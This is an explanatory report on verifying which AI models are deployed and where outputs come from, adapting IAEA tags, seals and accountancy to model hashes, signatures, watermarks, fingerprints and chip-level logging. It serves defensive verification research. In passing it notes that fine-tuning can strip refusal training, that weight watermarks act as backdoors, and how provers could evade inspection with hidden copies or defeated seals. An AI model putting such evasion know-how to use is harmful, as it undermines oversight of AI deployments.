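# Tamper-evident tags and seals for verifying which AI models are deployed and where their outputs come from

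## What has to be verified, and what nuclear safeguards offer

Inspectors use tags and seals to show that nobody has swapped, moved or opened an object while they were away. A tag identifies the object, and a seal records interference with it. Their best-known user is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has asked whether these tools, and the bookkeeping nuclear inspectors build around them, could support claims about which AI models run in a data centre and which model produced a given text, image or piece of code.

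Suppose a company declares that one of its data centres runs a single AI model, and that this model has passed the safety tests an agreement requires. A rival government won't take the company's word and wants proof, but the company won't hand over the model because anyone with a copy could run it.

A verifier has to answer four questions. Is the file the company presents the one that passed the tests? Is that model the one running on the machines? Is anything else running there? Which model produced a given output found elsewhere? Fully answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a company could show an inspector the approved file and run a different one, or run the approved model on half its machines and something else on the rest.

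### Models, chips and the two parties

Current AI models consist mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. During training, a program processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights in small steps until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. In early 2025, developers of the most capable models were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND.

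Weights are hard to inspect because they are a file. A copy is identical to the original and leaves it intact, so an inventory cannot reveal that a copy was made. Chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. Compute governance therefore regulates AI through the computing power ("compute") it needs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives several reasons for this approach. Advanced models require compute. Large installations are easier to spot than data or algorithms, and inspectors can measure their capacity. It is easier to keep others from using a chip than from using an idea. One manufacturer, TSMC, also makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by ruling out electricity, which has too many other uses for anyone to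 account for it all, and stored data, which takes up too little space.

The argument is weaker for smaller-scale activity. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they concede that a leading model may not need that scale to be dangerous. In the example, a regime built on their terms could reveal a good deal about the data centre but rather little about one copy of the model on a few machines elsewhere.

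The literature takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, here the company or the government answerable for it, and the verifier is the party that checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rivals bound by the same treaty may have to be both at once. They also describe the main political obstacle, the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance may expose things a state needs to hide. The problem is unusually severe for AI because the best evidence of which model is running is the file the prover most wants to protect.

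Baker and colleagues think states could accept declaring where their chips are, given that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. What the chips are doing is more sensitive, because an honest declaration would include model weights and training methods. To verify it, they propose technology that runs an agreed test on secret files and reveals only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail".

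Baker and colleagues think a verifier could not avoid all this by signing up as a customer and querying the public product. Such a test would miss every use the company keeps private, and a dishonest prover might recognise the tester. It would also reveal little about how the model was developed, which matters if the rule concerns training.

### The claims a verifier has to check

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into two goals, each with two parts. Their labels recur in later work on the subject.

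- **1.A: declared uses are as claimed.** The prover really did the training or inference it reported, and the declared models and outputs came from it.
- **1.B: declared uses obey the rules.** An honest declaration can still describe a breach, for instance a model that lacks a required approval, or training data that includes prohibited biological sequences.
- **2.A: known sites do nothing else.** The prover makes no large undeclared use of the computing clusters it has declared.
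- **2.B: no large clusters are missing from the declaration.** This covers hidden equipment inside a known data centre, secret sites, and large collections of chips spread over many places.

The verifier deduces that all use complies from two claims: every declared use complies, and no undeclared use exists. It can hold each claim only with some probability, and the scheme is about as strong as its weaker part, because a rational cheat takes the route with the lowest risk of detection. If a verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the chance of catching a rational cheat is about three in ten, and spending more on checking declarations will not raise it. Small violations in several categories can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each category at half the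 threshold for the whole.

Three of the four questions about the company's data centre fall under 1.A: what the model is, whether it is the one running, and where an output came from. The fourth, whether anything else is running, falls under 2.A. The company might also answer truthfully for this building but run a forbidden model in another, which falls under 2.B. Tags and seals contribute least to 1.B, because they cannot show that a model is safe. At most, they help show that the model now in use is the one somebody tested.

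### Tags, seals and two kinds of protection

*Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines a tag as any feature that identifies a particular item, whether the item already had it or somebody applied it. Serial numbers and bar codes are the simplest tags, but a scratch that helps a traveller recognise her suitcase is also one. AI models can have both kinds. Watermarks are signals that somebody deliberately places in the weights or outputs, while fingerprints are traits the model or its computation already has.

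A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't have to keep anyone out. It is tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. The lid of a jam jar works this way. A child can open the jar, but the button on the lid pops up when the vacuum breaks, so the next buyer can tell. A bank safe is tamper-resistant, meaning that interference is difficult or fails. It isn't necessarily tamper-evident, because a safe that a skilled thief has opened and closed again may look exactly as it did before. A trace is useful only if someone checks for it. Baker and colleagues, who call tamper-resistant hardware "tamper-proof", point out that hardware that only reveals tampering needs random inspections.

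The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats a sealing system as the container, the means of attaching the seal and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three, because an unbroken seal does not show that the contents are untouched if the container wall is damaged. The agency uses passive seals, which have no electronics and are used once, and active seals, in which a battery-powered circuit monitors a loop of, for example, optical fibre and logs each opening and closing. Both help maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item they have already checked has not changed since. With this record, they do not have to measure everything again on every visit.

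### How the IAEA checks a state

Nuclear safeguards are technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons, according to *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, which Madden wrote while working at the agency. They start from declarations, in which a state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators divide their sites into areas, measure what enters and leaves each one, take stock at intervals and send the figures to the IAEA through a national authority. IAEA inspectors then check the figures independently, on site and against the records. Keeping and checking this balance of material is called material accountancy. The IAEA calls it a measure of fundamental importance, and the rest of the safeguards system depends on it.

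Containment and surveillance, chiefly seals and cameras, complement the accounts by covering the time when no inspector is present. A broken seal does not by itself prove theft, so inspectors return to verify whether any material is missing. *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. The agency reports its conclusions every year. The strongest, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to an EU statement to the agency's board (2026), the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 more. The agency could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared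 at several facilities.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of the strongest version of nuclear safeguards, though undiscovered violations would not be counted. The earlier version failed more than once. It concentrated on declared facilities and missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors wider access.

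The two goals set out by Baker and colleagues, adapted from an IAEA framework, are roughly correctness and completeness. The IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The last two have close counterparts in 2.A and 2.B. An AI regime that sealed every declared data centre and looked nowhere else would repeat the mistake of the early safeguards.

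The parallel is weaker for the objects being inspected. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which, as Baker remarks, makes them unusually easy to track. If a seal on a drum of uranium fails, inspectors can still weigh the drum, but a chip weighs the same whichever model it has run. Seals can show that nobody has removed or altered the chip, but a verifier who wants to know what it computed needs a record made at the time and a reason to trust it. Much of the technical work on AI verification aims to provide such a record.

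### What exists for AI

No regime of this kind operates for AI. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected other experts' estimates for verification through features of the chips themselves, which ranged from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Such a wide range is to be expected because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

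In the meantime, many developers voluntarily publish the safety procedures they say they follow, and the EU, the United States and China have adopted laws or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems. This self-reporting amounts to a nuclear declaration that no inspector checks, and the UN board is clear that it does not replace outside verification.

Export controls have more force, but they restrict who can buy chips, not how the owners use them. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Because these controls don't distinguish between uses, they affect harmless ones as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues see a commercial argument for verification, because governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries if sellers could show how buyers used their chips.

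Diplomacy between the US and China has so far stayed well short of inspection. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, and China had not said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

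*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that somebody can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries could accept will take more research and testing, along with talks with public authorities and industry.

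## Giving a model an identity that can be checked

Before checking what is running in the company's data centre, a verifier has to know whether the file the company presents is the one that passed the tests. There are three ways to identify a set of weights. The developer can compute and sign a hash of the file, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer can also train a watermark into the weights, or an examiner can measure the model's fingerprint. A hash shows whether two files are identical. Watermarks and fingerprints give evidence that one model descends from another, which is a weaker claim but sometimes more useful.

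### Hashes and signed records

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a number of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone who has the hash of a model's weights file can therefore recognise the file without having a copy of it, and cannot work out the weights from the hash. This suits a company that is willing to have its model identified but not to hand it over.

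In the example, the testers would compute the hash on the day of the tests, and both sides would keep a copy. Months later, an inspector would have the installed file hashed again and compare the two hashes. If they match, the installed file is, for all practical purposes, identical to the tested one. If they differ, the file has changed, but the inspector cannot tell from the hashes whether one weight changed or the whole model. The inspector also has to trust the machine that computes the second hash. If the company computed it alone and reported a match, it could have just copied the old hash from its records.

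A digital signature shows who vouched for the record. The signer creates it with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing AI models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A model usually comes as a bundle of files that includes the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. The format lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. An altered file no longer matches its listed hash, and any change to the list makes the signature check fail. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

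The format accepts several kinds of key, which differ in how much they reveal about the signer. A signature made with a bare key shows only that whoever holds the key signed the list, so the inspector must find out separately who that is. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, instead issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, such as an email account, and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models. The owner of an identity can check the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name. The log also makes backdating harder, which helps a verifier establish that a record existed before a dispute began.

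Model signing is in commercial use. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, including a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. To verify a model, a customer downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source program. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing specification, reported that Google was prototyping model signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced a tool that validates signatures inside Kubernetes, software that many data centres use to manage their programs.

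These systems protect customers from a tampered download. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, and both want the file to arrive intact. Under a treaty, however, the signer may be the party under suspicion. A company could put its genuine signature on a forbidden model, so a verifier would want a signature from whoever ran the tests.

The signature also covers only the file in storage. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that Sigstore's signatures do not cover training data or the model's outputs. Sharif also notes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. Google (2025) planned to extend signing to datasets and then build on that signing to create tamper-proof records about models.

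### How long a signature lasts

Under an agreement, an inspector in 2046 might need to verify a record signed in 2026. A signature is secure only while nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it. Anyone who could solve it could forge the testers' signature and attach a backdated record to a new model.

Many current signatures use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore standardised replacements, including the signature scheme ML-DSA, which uses structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks problems of this type. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, judged that the attack is nowhere near breaking the standards. Even 2^1000 quantum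 operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. The result matters because, if designers scaled the schemes up in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can replace a scheme quickly.

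NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should move to them faster. Organisations have barely begun to do so for signatures. Ryan (2026) found in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that some systems had started to sign software with ML-DSA, but that protocols used it less often than the companion standard for exchanging keys.

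The signatures now in wide use may be at greater risk. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate switch to alternatives after AI companies had privately warned the government, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The agency did not publish what the companies had found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list of algorithms it told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance recommended the same alternatives, so the advisory would have listed them with or without a new attack. This matters for model records because users who follow the instructions for an early version of the model-signing program,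 in PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, create a key on P-256, one of the curves Valsorda suspects.

Neither the lattice results nor Valsorda's inference concerns hash functions. If the signature could no longer be trusted, a verifier who had stored the hash itself securely since the day of the tests could still recognise the file, but one relying on a signed copy from the company could not.

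### When the weights change

Suppose the company's model has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file takes up 140 GB, so the model needs at least two 80 GB chips to hold it in memory. To save memory, operators often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up slightly more than 35 GB and fits on one chip, and it answers most questions much as before. But almost every byte of the file is different, so the new hash is unrelated to the old one. Fine-tuning, a usually brief round of further training, also changes the hash, even if it changes the weights only slightly. Saving identical weights in another file format changes the hash too.

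An inspector comparing hashes cannot tell that the 35 GB version came from the approved model, because the two files have different hashes. If quantization always gives the same result, the testers can repeat it on the approved file and register the second hash too. Further training is harder to reproduce, and every new version would need its own record and perhaps its own tests.

Exact tags therefore suit frozen deployments, in which a company declares a model and then leaves it unchanged for months. Their strictness is an advantage there, because even a small change to the weights from a short round of fine-tuning can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A hash would expose the change immediately, even though the altered model may look nearly identical by most other measures.

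A rule about a family of models needs a looser test of identity than a matching hash. If an agreement restricted a dangerous model and everything derived from it, a list of forbidden hashes would miss a compressed copy, because compressing a file changes its hash.

### Watermarks placed in the weights

The oldest research on tagging weights was meant to protect property. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues wanted owners to be able to recognise their models after others had adapted them, and believed theirs was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. They hid a 256-bit message in one layer of a small network that sorted images into ten classes.

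The key to the message is a table of random numbers, *X*, with one row for each bit. To read bit *j*, the examiner takes the weights of the marked layer, *w* (averaged so that the order of the layer's filters makes no difference), multiplies each by the corresponding number in row *j*, and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative:

*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

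To write the message, the developer changes what training tries to minimise. Normally this is a measure of the network's mistakes, *E*₀. Uchida and colleagues added a second term, *E*ᴿ, which is large when the bits come out wrong, so that training minimised

*E*(*w*) = *E*₀(*w*) + *λE*ᴿ(*w*),

where *λ* sets how much the message counts. A large network has many sets of weights that do its job about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also carries the message. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images, against 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. When the researchers instead altered the weights after training, they could write all 256 bits correctly only by letting the error rate rise to 10.57 per cent.

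The owner records the key and the message, and may deposit both with a third party. An examiner later applies the key to a suspect model and counts the bits that match the message. All 256 bits survived fine-tuning, even on a different set of images. They also survived pruning, a form of compression that sets the smallest weights to zero, when it removed up to 65 per cent of the weights in the layer. At 80 per cent, 2 bits were wrong. In preliminary trials, deliberate interference corrupted between 0.4 and 30.9 per cent of the bits, depending on which layer held the mark.

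A partly damaged watermark may still be good evidence, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to match most of its bits by chance. When the researchers applied a key to an unmarked network, 53 per cent of the bits were wrong, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. If each bit read from an unrelated model is a fair coin toss, the chance that all 256 match is 1 in 2^256. In the worst case of interference, about 177 bits still matched, and an unrelated model has less than a one in a billion chance of matching that many. This calculation holds only if the owner chose the key without reference to the suspect model, so a watermark record, like a hash, needs a trustworthy date.

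These figures come from a network that is very small by current standards, and its marked layer had only 576 averaged weights to hide the message in. Five years later, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni still counted survival through fine-tuning, compression and transfer to new tasks among the hardest problems in the field (*Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, 2022). They used a secret key to choose which weights carry the message, set those weights before training, and kept them fixed throughout.

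Reading such a mark requires access to the weights, as *Digital Passport* (2019) points out, and the weights are what the company most wants to protect. The same paper describes later designs that an examiner can check remotely, by sending the model particular inputs and looking for agreed answers. It cites an analysis by Adi and colleagues that treats this kind of mark as a deliberate backdoor, a hidden response that somebody has trained into the model. A safety regulator might not welcome one in a model it is about to approve. (Watermarks in everyday text and images are a different technique, which marks what the model produces.)

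A match shows that the model or one of its ancestors went through the key holder's training, but not which version the model is. The approved model and a version fine-tuned to be dangerous could carry the same intact message. The method also depends on the developer's cooperation during training, and a developer secretly building a forbidden model would have no reason to mark it.

### Fingerprints the model already has

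Fingerprinting avoids that dependence. The examiner measures a chosen trait in a reference model and stores the result. Later the examiner measures the same trait in a suspect model and declares a match if the similarity between the two results passes a threshold. The developer does not have to add anything, so the method works on models already in circulation, and a verifier can hold the record if it has had enough access to the reference model to measure the trait.

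Researchers have tried to identify models by many traits. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) cites methods that compare models' weight matrices, internal representations of text, attention patterns (how a model relates parts of a text to one another) or responses to chosen concepts. Some of these methods need the weights, while others work through a public interface. *Stemma* (2026) looks for signs of a model's ancestry in its decision regions, the sets of inputs to which it gives the same answer.

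*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusals to identify a specific model or the family it belongs to. Language models learn to refuse harmful requests, and the difference between their internal activity when they refuse and when they comply can be summarised as a list of numbers called the refusal vector. A model's vector stayed highly similar to the original after quantization, fine-tuning, adding adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and merging with other models. The method was vulnerable to changes that break the model's safety training.

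This weakness can help or hinder an examiner checking compliance with a safety agreement. If the examiner expected the approved model, a poor match would be a reason to look closer. But if the examiner were searching for descendants of a restricted model, the ones without safety training would be the most worrying and the easiest to miss.

A verifier needs to know both how similar related models' fingerprints are and how often unrelated models score as high. The rate of false matches matters more as the verifier checks more models. If a fingerprint wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand, that would be tolerable for a single comparison with a declared model, but a verifier who screened 10,000 unrelated models for descent from a forbidden one would expect ten false matches. Raising the similarity threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the real descendants.

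"Unrelated" is also hard to define. Developers may train on much of the same public text, use similar designs, or train one model on another's answers, and any of these could make two models alike even if neither contains the other's weights. A fingerprint match is therefore best treated as a reason to ask for the weights or the training records. Two models derived from the same original may also match each other as closely as they match the original, so a fingerprint is a poor way to show that the company is running the exact version that passed.

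### Records made by the chips

Hashes, watermarks and fingerprints identify a model only after somebody has presented or found it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposed that chips gather evidence of which models they had been used to train. Shavit wanted governments to be able to detect large training runs that broke agreed rules, without seeing anybody's data or weights.

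A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a cluster holds a piece of it, called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work at random times, copies the shard to storage that the prover controls, and computes a hash of the copy. The hash stays in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The weights stay with the prover.

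Inspectors later choose chips at random. They read out the hashes, look for signs of tampering with the logging, and check the serial number, which also confirms that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. For each hash, the prover has to produce a matching training transcript, which is a hashed record of the run's data, settings and intermediate weights. The two sides then check, using a method that keeps the contents secret, that this transcript would have led to that snapshot of the weights. A shard of the weights contains millions or billions of values, so Shavit thinks it plausible that a prover would find it very hard to produce a false history that ends in the same numbers.

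This last check is the difficult part because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Hardware also does not reproduce training exactly, so even a faithful repetition may produce slightly different weights and therefore a different hash. Shavit leaves the design of a test that needs less computing and tolerates such differences as an open research problem. A finished model would be simpler to check because its weights do not change while it answers questions. In a footnote, Shavit suggests that chips could take snapshots during inference in a similar way. The verifier would need hashes of the individual shards, since the hash of the complete file would match none of them.

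Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Let *C* be the number of chips the prover owns, *H* the computing that a rule allows for one training run, *a* the computing a chip does per day, *T* the length of the run in days and *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day. If inspectors want to catch a violation with probability *p* and the inspection period is as long as the run, the number of chips they need to sample in each period is at least

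*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/*aTC*)(1 − e^(−*fT*))).

The fraction *H*/*aTC* is the share of the prover's chips that the illegal part of the run must occupy. The next term is the chance that such a chip has saved at least one snapshot.

As an example, the limit could be the computing needed to train a 280-billion-weight successor to Chinchilla, about 115,000 days of work for one NVIDIA H100 chip. A snapshot saved before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee applies only to runs at least twice that size. If the second half of a run exactly twice the limit lasts 30 days, it uses about 3,800 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will save at least one in that time. If the prover owns 10 million chips, inspectors must sample about 6,300 a month, or 77,000 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of finding one that took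 part.

For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as powerful, the sample rises to about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Smaller training runs are much harder to catch because they occupy fewer chips. If the limit were the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the sample from 10 million H100s would be 2.4 million chips a year.

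The estimate assumes that the chips have the necessary firmware and that the inspectors know where they are. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the security features his design requires. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and he knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those the prover had agreed to have monitored. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually allow verification with smaller margins of error than any other approach, but they also list unsolved technical problems, the risk of untrustworthy suppliers, and the possibility that states would need to replace insecure chips.

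### A copy is as good as the original

A nuclear inspector who finds the right tag and an intact seal on a drum of uranium can conclude that the uranium is in the drum and therefore not in a bomb factory. A matching hash does not rule out other copies of a model. The company could show the inspector the approved file, correctly signed and unaltered, while running an identical file in another building. Both files would pass the same test, and it would be meaningless to call either one the original.

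This defeats material accountancy, because weights can be copied to a new place without leaving the old one. The 35 GB version of the model in the example would fit on an ordinary memory stick. A ledger of copies would depend entirely on people reporting the copies they made. A company also cannot prove that it has given a model up, because witnesses who watched it erase the file would know only that one copy was gone.

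Watermarks help a little. Uchida and colleagues suggested that an owner could put a different mark in each copy it distributes, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the recipient it came from. This works only after somebody has found the copy, and it doesn't show how many others remain hidden. Shavit acknowledges that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, its weights can be "copied undetectably" and run on consumer hardware. His proposal doesn't cover preventing that, which he treats as a separate problem.

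A verifier can tag and seal the chips that run a model, and nobody can duplicate those chips by copying a file. If the model is too large or too heavily used to run on a few consumer machines, control over the chips limits how useful an extra copy is.

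## Choosing a seal and judging how far to trust it

An inspector sealing the company's chips has to choose a seal and then judge how much an unbroken one proves. The IAEA has relied on one simple design since the 1960s and is only now replacing it. Starting in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, tried to open seals and close them again without leaving a trace, and it succeeded with every seal it studied.

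### How IAEA seals work

The IAEA puts seals on nuclear material, on equipment that is critical to a facility, and on its own cameras and instruments. A data centre has counterparts to all three: the cabinets that hold the chips, the network equipment that connects them, and any monitors the verifier installs. Most seals stay in place for months or years, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. When the inspector returns, an unbroken seal is useful only if the inspector can tell that it is the one originally attached, because someone could have replaced it with a new seal of the same type.

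Recognizing a seal usually depends on a random detail that nobody can reproduce. One IAEA seal for nuclear fuel stored under water is a bolt containing randomly arranged metal discs and a pin that ruptures. An automatic reader identifies the bolt by comparing the disc arrangement with a stored record, and the pin shows whether the seal is intact.

Arms control researchers applied the same idea to tags. A reflective particle tag is a clear coating full of tiny reflective crystals that sticks to an object such as a missile. The crystals glint in a pattern unique to that patch of coating when lit from different angles, and inspectors compare photographs of the pattern from two visits. The tag identifies the surface but doesn't seal anything shut. On a chip, it could show that the casing was the same one as before.

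The physical condition of a passive seal may show that somebody opened it, but not when. An active seal logs the time, but it needs power and can break down. The IAEA reported in 2025 that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems had worked in more than 99.9 per cent of uses. That figure measures how reliably the equipment works, not how well it resists attack. The IAEA had also begun replacing its previous electronic seal with a new active model, which was in use at eight facilities in four states.

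A seal that records when a cabinet is opened would be useful in the company's data centre, where technicians would often open cabinets to replace faulty parts. An inspector could compare the logged openings with the repair records. A passive seal would need replacing after every repair.

Inspectors would also have to examine the container and the seal's attachment to it, as they do for any sealing system. This is harder for computers than for uranium, because a drum has continuous walls, while a cabinet of AI chips needs openings for power, cooling and data cables. If the seal and cabinet were both intact, the inspector could tell that nobody had removed the chips, but not which programs had reached them through the data cables.

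Where nuclear material is difficult to reach, the IAEA often covers each credible removal route with two devices, such as a seal and a camera. The two must work independently, so that no single fault or type of interference can defeat both. If a seal has a 70 per cent chance of revealing an intrusion and an independent camera has an 80 per cent chance, an intruder escapes both 6 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.2). The intruder's chances may be much better if the devices share a power supply or a network connection, both of which the company would normally control in a data centre.

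### Replacing the metal cap seal

The IAEA's traditional seal is a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an inspector loops a wire around the item and through the seal, then snaps a cap onto the base. The cap and base both have unique markings on the inside. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency records these markings before it issues the seal. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff verify it.

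The design is cheap, simple and easy to attach. Its main drawback is that the inspector leaves the site without a final answer, and staff in Vienna then have to spend time and money on each seal. Age is another drawback. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, points out that the longer a seal stays in place, the longer an adversary has to plan an attack on it. The same is true of a design, and anyone who finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness for as long as the design remains in service.

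The search for a successor took years. *Development of a Ceramic Tamper Indicating Seal* (Krementz, Brinkman and colleagues, 2013) described one candidate, and in 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a new passive seal. According to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), IAEA staff had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and the seal also had to be acceptable to other inspectorates that share the agency's equipment. The paper adds that the old seal was harder to replace because it had become part of the culture of safeguards.

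The agency chose the field verifiable passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate. It needs no tools to attach, no battery and no maintenance. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and sends them to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with a special reader and compares the images on the spot. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. Inspectors used to keep these records by hand. By 2025 the new seal was gradually replacing the old one.

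A quick answer would matter even more in a data centre. If a seal failed its examination in Vienna two weeks after a visit, the company would have had that time to change what was in the cabinet, and the inspector would already have closed the cabinet again with a new seal. However, checking on site requires the verifier to protect the reader and its reference photographs as carefully as the seals.

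The IAEA reports that inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021, 26,000 in 2023 and a little over 24,000 in 2025. These totals cover only the seals checked in each year, so a seal that stays on for several years may not appear in all of them. Wagman counts more than 17,000 of the seals verified in 2021 as passive. Some storage sites can do without a seal on each container. By the end of 2024, the agency had equipped five facilities in four states with a laser system that detects anyone entering a defined area. A data centre with thousands of cabinets would present the same choice between sealing each cabinet and guarding the room.

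### The Los Alamos tests

The Los Alamos team, which included Roger Johnston, counted a seal as defeated if someone could open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without detection. Tearing a seal off did not count, because the next inspector would notice. In its first study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, the team defeated all 79 designs using quick, low-tech methods. Some of these seals were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and accounting.

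The collection then grew to 94 seals, which took between three seconds and two hours to defeat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997). It reached 213 by 2005 (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, *Nuclear Safeguards & Security*, 2005) and 244 a year later (Johnston, *Research on Improving Cargo Security*).

| Year | Seals studied | Attacks demonstrated | Share used in nuclear safeguards | Mean time | Median time | Correlation of time with price |
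|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 94 | 132 | not given | 4 minutes | not given | very weak |
| 2005 | 213 | 307 | 16% | 2.7 minutes | 1 minute | 0.14 |
| 2006 | 244 | 393 | about 19% | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds | 0.10 |

These are running totals, so adding them together would count the same results more than once. The mix of designs changed and the team had more practice, so the falling times do not show that seals were getting worse.

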